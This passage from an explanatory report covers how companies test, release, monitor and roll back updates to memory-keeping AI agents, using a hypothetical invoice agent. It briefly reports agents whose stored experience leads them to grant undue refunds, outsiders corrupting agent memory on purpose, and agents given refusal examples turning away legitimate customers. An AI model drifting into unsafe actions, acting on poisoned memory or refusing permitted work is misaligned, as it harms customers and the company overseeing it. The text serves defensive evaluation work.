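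6. **Repeat at intervals.** The company should keep every copy of the memory, so that it can find the last one that passed.

The test should use many more cases than the published simulations did. Suppose the agent grants 2 of 100 refund requests that it should refuse when its memory is cleared, and 12 of 100 when its memory is loaded. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 3 to 17, so memory is very probably making the agent worse. If it grants 12 in both conditions, memory isn't the cause, but the agent is still unsafe.

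How often a company should test depends on how much damage it can accept between tests. Zhao and colleagues tested after every 20 tasks and found that unsafe actions rose early and stayed high, and that safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. It therefore makes sense to test most often in the first weeks. But a company that stopped testing after round 50 would have missed the collapse at round 60. An agent that handles 200 cases a week and is tested weekly can act on a harmful lesson up to 200 times before anyone notices, so a company might also run the test whenever an unusual action receives a high rating.

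If the agent fails tests with its memory loaded, the tester can remove half of the records retrieved in the failed cases, rerun those cases several times, and repeat the process on whichever half causes the failures. This finds a single bad rule quickly. It works less well if the harm comes from many ordinary records that each make the agent more likely to act, as in the experiments with harmless tasks. Showing the agent fewer records may then help more than deleting any one of them.

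Another option is to add examples of refusals. Zhao and colleagues mixed experience from 50 harmful tasks into the agents' memory. Unsafe actions rose much less when that experience included refusals, but agents also completed fewer harmless tasks. The legitimate twins would reveal this problem, for example if an agent stopped giving undue refunds but also began turning away customers with broken products.

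Outsiders can also corrupt an agent's memory on purpose. The same comparison can reveal the effects if the test cases cover the behaviour the attacker wanted.

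## Releasing, monitoring and reversing updates

An update should pass several checks before it handles real work, including a safety test with the agent's memory loaded. The update may be a sentence in the prompt, a correction rule, a tool or a batch of lessons. Software companies have long used a fixed procedure for releasing updates. Agents need a few additions to it because their memory changes between releases and their results vary from run to run.

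### A release, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical invoice company wants to release an instruction telling its agent to work out a supplier's date format from the supplier's other dates.

1. **Record the version.** *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, includes prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies in what a version can cover. The company should add the exact model and a dated copy of the memory store, or it can't reproduce last Tuesday's agent.
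2. **Test the error.** The old and new versions both process stored invoices with ambiguous dates, including some from suppliers who write the month first. Nobody has used these invoices to write the instruction.
3. **Test earlier successes.** Both versions process a broad set of invoices that the agent used to get right.
4. **Test safety.** The new version goes through the safety cases with its memory loaded.
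5. **Release to a small share.** The new version handles 10 percent of incoming invoices, and the old version handles the rest.
6. **Widen or reverse.** The company compares the results with limits it set in advance. It keeps the old version ready to run until the new one has handled all the invoices for some weeks.

In step 3, the average score may not show that an update broke tasks the old version passed. If the old version passes 90 of 100 invoices and the new one passes 92, the update may have fixed 2 and broken none, or fixed 7 and broken 5. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) therefore bases approval on which tasks went from pass to fail and which went from fail to pass. The method prepares one candidate at a time and either promotes or discards it.

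Some of these changes are noise. If an agent has a 95 percent chance of getting each of 300 invoices right, two runs of the same version will produce about 14 apparent regressions and as many apparent fixes. The company should run the old version twice to see how many changes occur without any update.

Step 5 mainly limits the damage from serious faults. Ten percent of the invoices is 20 a week, and at a 5 percent error rate, one of them will be wrong on average. An alarm set at four errors a week would then have a 1.6 percent chance of going off falsely in any given week. If the new version gets a quarter of its invoices wrong, the alarm has a 77 percent chance of going off in the first week. But 20 invoices are far too few to reveal a rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 percent. During this stage, each version needs its own copy of the memory, because notes saved by the new version would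 otherwise reach the old one.

Restoring an old prompt takes seconds, but it does not remove the notes the agent saved or reverse the entries it made under the new prompt. Restoring the old memory as well would delete correct lessons saved since the release. If the harness labels every note and entry with the version that produced it, the company can withdraw the suspect notes and have the clerk check the affected entries.

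### Why approval needs fresh cases

AgentDevel runs the agent on a set of development tasks, writes an update to address the failures, and uses the same tasks to decide whether to approve the update. It uses a separate test set only once, after the last update, so this test can show whether the finished agent is better but can't prevent a poor update from being approved earlier. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, the share of faults repaired rose from 11 to 22 percent.

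Testing an update for approval on the same tasks that prompted it can inflate the result, because the update may contain the answers to those tasks. For example, the rule "Supplier X writes the day first" fixes every invoice from supplier X in the test set but none from other suppliers.

Picking the update with the best test score also inflates the measured gain, even if no update contains any answers. Suppose the company tries 20 rewordings that have no real effect on accuracy. Each one changes the outcome on 10 of 100 test invoices, and each change is equally likely to be a fix or a regression. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to gain almost 6 percentage points, although its expected gain on new invoices is zero.

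Cheng and colleagues avoid this in their program-repair streams by using separate tasks to write an update, decide whether to approve it, track the agent's progress and measure the final result. The invoice company can do the same fairly easily because it receives 200 new invoices a week. It should keep all of a supplier's invoices in the same set, and replace the approval set regularly, since people who see its results will start to write updates that suit it.

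### Repairs that pass and are still wrong

Fresh test cases are of little use if none of them depends on what has changed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, measured how often faulty repairs pass tests for this reason. They wrote 73 tasks, most about programs affected by documented changes in Python, Node.js or the database software SQLite. In one task, the program still runs without an error, but Python's `sum` function now returns a more accurate total that no longer matches the totals stored in a ledger.

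For each task, the researchers assembled possible repairs from code fragments, ran every combination on the real software and compared the results with hidden tests. They could then count how many wrong repairs a release check would let through. The table gives the results for the 52 affected tasks in the test set.

| Cases in the release check | Wrong repairs released |
|---|---|
| Typical inputs | 41.0% |
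| Typical inputs and one case written from the release note | 6.5% |
| Typical inputs and up to three cases that GPT-5.6-luna wrote from the release note | 7.0% |
| The same, without cases where GPT-5.6-luna thought the old result no longer had to hold | 15.7% |

All four checks blocked only 1 percent of correct repairs. The expected results came from running the old program on the old software, so no model had to supply them. Performance was worse in the last row because a model decided which old results still mattered, and it tended to exclude the cases that revealed the change.

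These percentages measure the check, not how often a model makes a wrong repair, and they depend on which wrong repairs the researchers included. With a larger set of fragments, the check on typical inputs released 27.8 percent of the wrong repairs. Among wrong repairs chosen because they matched the old results on typical inputs, an average of 16.8 percent per task still passed when the check included the extra case.

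In a further experiment, models wrote whole programs. For gpt-oss-20b, the extra case lowered the share of wrong programs released from 51.7 to 11.4 percent. GPT-5.6-luna wrote fewer wrong programs, but they were harder to catch. The share released fell only from 71.3 to 48.1 percent, a result based on 23 programs. The models' own tests were a poor substitute. The tests gpt-oss-20b wrote rejected 65 percent of its correct programs because their expected results were wrong.

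If the accounting vendor announces that it has swapped tax codes 2 and 3, the invoice company should test an invoice that needs one of those codes. The old software can supply the expected tax amount but not the expected code, because the swap changed which code is correct.

Weeks of testing can miss a regression. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a system prompt instruction that limited Claude Code, its coding agent, to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Anthropic saw no regressions in several weeks of internal tests and released the instruction on 16 April 2026. It later removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for two models. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

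Two other changes had already made Claude Code worse for some users in March. One lowered the default reasoning effort. The other passed code reviews and automated tests but contained a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, they looked like a general, inconsistent decline that was hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to this prompt. It has also promised waiting periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the agent less capable.

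### Approving updates before release or during use

An agent that saves a lesson after one task and uses it in the next skips this procedure. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises against this and calls for updates to be "validated before deployed, not modified at runtime". It recommends collecting feedback on individual actions, whole tasks and whole sessions, testing changes offline and releasing them gradually. It also recommends an alarm for failures in the feedback system itself, since these can stop improvement without anyone noticing.

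AWS acknowledges that updating an agent during use gives faster feedback, but warns that noisy feedback can make the agent worse and that a bad automatic update affects every running copy. The guidance cites no experiment and recommends Amazon's own evaluation service. The warning applies fully to a shared prompt, but much less to a note that the agent retrieves for only one supplier.

Waiting has a cost too. If the agent misreads six dates a week and a release takes four weeks, it will misread about 24 more dates before the correction arrives. Cheng and colleagues give a condition for when an approval rule does more good than harm:

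$$\pi \alpha G > (1-\pi)\beta L$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of proposed updates that help, $G$ is their average gain, and $L$ is the average loss from the others. The rule accepts a share $\alpha$ of the helpful updates and a share $\beta$ of the harmful ones.

Suppose 70 percent of proposed updates help, by 3 points each, and the rest do harm. A loose approval rule accepts 90 percent of the helpful updates and 40 percent of the harmful ones, while a strict rule accepts 30 percent of the helpful ones and 2 percent of the harmful ones. If each harmful update loses 3 points, the loose rule gains an average of 1.5 points per proposal and the strict rule gains 0.6. If each harmful update loses 20 points, the loose rule loses an average of 0.5 points per proposal and the strict rule gains 0.5. A loose rule therefore makes sense when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse.

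Experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit this reasoning. When each kind of task had its own instruction, the average score on the final tests was 0.764 without updates. A strict rule for accepting updates raised it to 0.862. The rule accepted 63 updates in 27 streams, and none lowered the next score. A looser rule raised the average to 0.953, although 11 of the 287 updates it accepted lowered the next score. Delaying all updates until the last round scored 0.041 lower than making them one at a time under the strict rule.

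When all tasks shared one instruction, the looser rule averaged 0.707 over eight streams, worse than the 0.775 average with no updates. These program-repair tasks have reliable tests, so a loose rule is likely to help less where feedback is poor.

A reasonable compromise is to let the invoice agent use a new note on one supplier's date format immediately, as long as the clerk checks the next few entries. Any update that applies to all suppliers, or affects approvals, payments or permissions, would go through the full release process.

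### Monitoring 200 invoices a week

After the release, the company needs to distinguish a real decline from an unlucky week. At a 5 percent error rate, the clerk finds an average of 10 errors in 200 invoices. If errors are independent, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{200 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 3.1$$

A common rule sets the alarm at three standard deviations above the average, which here means 20 or more errors in a week. A false alarm would occur about once in seven years. But if the error rate rises to 8 percent, the average is only 16 errors a week. The chance of reaching 20 in a given week is then 17.9 percent, so the alarm would take an average of 5.6 weeks to go off.

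A cumulative-sum chart responds faster to a small, lasting rise because it adds up evidence from several weeks. With $x_t$ errors in week $t$, the company calculates

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 13)$$

starting from zero, and investigates when $S_t$ reaches 9. The reference value of 13 lies halfway between the 10 errors expected at the old rate and the 16 expected at the higher one.

| Week | Errors | Calculation | Sum |
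|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0 + 14 − 13 | 1 |
| 2 | 17 | 1 + 17 − 13 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 + 12 − 13 | 4 |
| 4 | 19 | 4 + 19 − 13 | 10: alarm |

No single week in this example reaches 20. At an 8 percent error rate, the chart takes 3.6 weeks on average to raise an alarm, about two weeks less than the simple rule. It also produces fewer false alarms, roughly one every 500 weeks compared with one every 375.

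Errors are rarely independent, because misunderstanding one supplier can cause several in a week. If errors always came in pairs, the standard deviation would be 4.4, and 20 errors would be only 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The company should check the limits against its own past weeks. A separate chart of the recurrence rate for each costly known error would show a problem that is hard to see in the total.

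An alarm does not show whether the update caused the decline. To find out, the company can run the previous version on the same invoices in a test copy of the software. If that version fails too, the cause is probably a change in the invoices or the environment, and reversing the update won't help.

### Why the company has to check stored results

These charts work because the clerk looks at what the agent stored. The Experience Rot tests showed that neither error messages nor the agent's own reports reveal silent failures, and that read-back catches only some of them.

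Checking every entry takes a lot of work, but checking only a small sample makes the charts slow to detect a change. If the clerk checks 40 random entries a week, the three-standard-deviation rule sets the alarm at seven errors. A rise in the error rate from 5 to 8 percent would then take about 27 weeks on average to trigger it.

A sample is much better at finding a new kind of error. Suppose a change in a tax code causes errors in four of the week's 200 entries. A random sample of 40 has a 59 percent chance of including at least one. The clerk can find the others from that one entry by recognising the cause and searching for entries with the same tax code. Staff can improve the odds by checking some entries from every tax code and supplier group, but they also need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

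### When a tool changes under the same version number

Recording the versions of an agent's tools does not guarantee that the tools will keep behaving the same way. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to 59 tools on 16 published tool servers. Over 77 days, the responses of 7 tools changed by more than their normal variation, although the recorded server versions stayed the same.

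Three of the seven reported weather data, which is supposed to change. A fourth recommended documentation pages, and its answers gradually changed until, by day 55, they bore no resemblance to the originals. In the other three, only the wording of error messages changed. This happened after the researchers reinstalled the servers, apparently because the installation picked up a different version of an underlying library. The study found no sign of malice, and it reports no case like the reversed priority numbers in Experience Rot. Seven in 59 is therefore a poor estimate of how often changes break an agent's stored calls.

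ProbeID is designed to detect such changes. When a company first accepts a tool, ProbeID sends it many test requests and stores the answers. Later it repeats some of the requests, ignores fields such as timestamps, and blocks the tool if too many answers differ. With a fixed limit on the final day's data, it blocked 3 of the 7 changed tools and one tool whose apparent difference was a measurement error. Three of the four changed tools it missed had only one test request, so they could never exceed the limit. The fourth tool's answers varied too much from the start.

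A second experiment replaced tools on four servers with versions that returned some wrong values. Across 16 tasks, the agent received wrong values in 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could check, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID, it received them in 20 of 1,159 calls, affecting 9 tasks. All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test requests never triggered the altered behaviour. One of them, a unit converter for batches, had only seven different test requests. The benchmark reported 100 percent task success with and without the wrong values, so monitoring task success alone would not have revealed the problem.

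The checks also required many test calls, an average of 502 each in one run. The invoice company needs far fewer because it knows which behaviour matters. Every morning, the harness could use a test copy of the accounting software to enter one invoice for each tax code and compare the tax amounts with the expected ones. That would catch a swapped code before the agent used it, provided the vendor updates the test copy no later than the live system.

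### Legal duties for systems that keep learning

The EU AI Act makes some of this practice mandatory for high-risk systems. Article 15(4), as adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to mitigate any such feedback loops. A recruitment agent that stores its own rejections as examples of unsuitable applicants would create such a loop. An invoice agent that saves unchecked entries as examples would too, but the Act does not list invoice entry as a high-risk use.

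Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after it is substantially modified. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider had determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. It is unclear whether an agent that only saves notes "continues to learn" in this sense, just as the meaning of adaptiveness is unclear. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

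These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into products covered by EU safety legislation. Systems already on the market have a grace period under Article 111(2), but a later significant change in their design generally ends it. Companies that update such systems therefore need a record of what each update changed.

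The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, in its application for authorisation. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices with AI divides the plan into three parts, which a company could adapt to an unregulated agent.

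| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes | A version for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and their limits | The agent may save suppliers' date formats and usual cost accounts, but may not change approval limits or permissions |
| Modification protocol | The data, test methods, pass marks and update procedure | Each batch of notes must reduce errors on fresh invoices and pass the safety cases, then handle 10 percent of invoices for two weeks |
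| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control the risks | A wrong date format could affect every invoice from one supplier, so the clerk checks the first five after each new note |

Such a plan suits a device whose manufacturer retrains one model for one purpose. An agent that writes its own notes is harder to cover because nobody knows in advance what it will write. The plan can still limit the notes to certain subjects and set tests they must pass, and the harness can block any note that doesn't meet these requirements from being saved or used.
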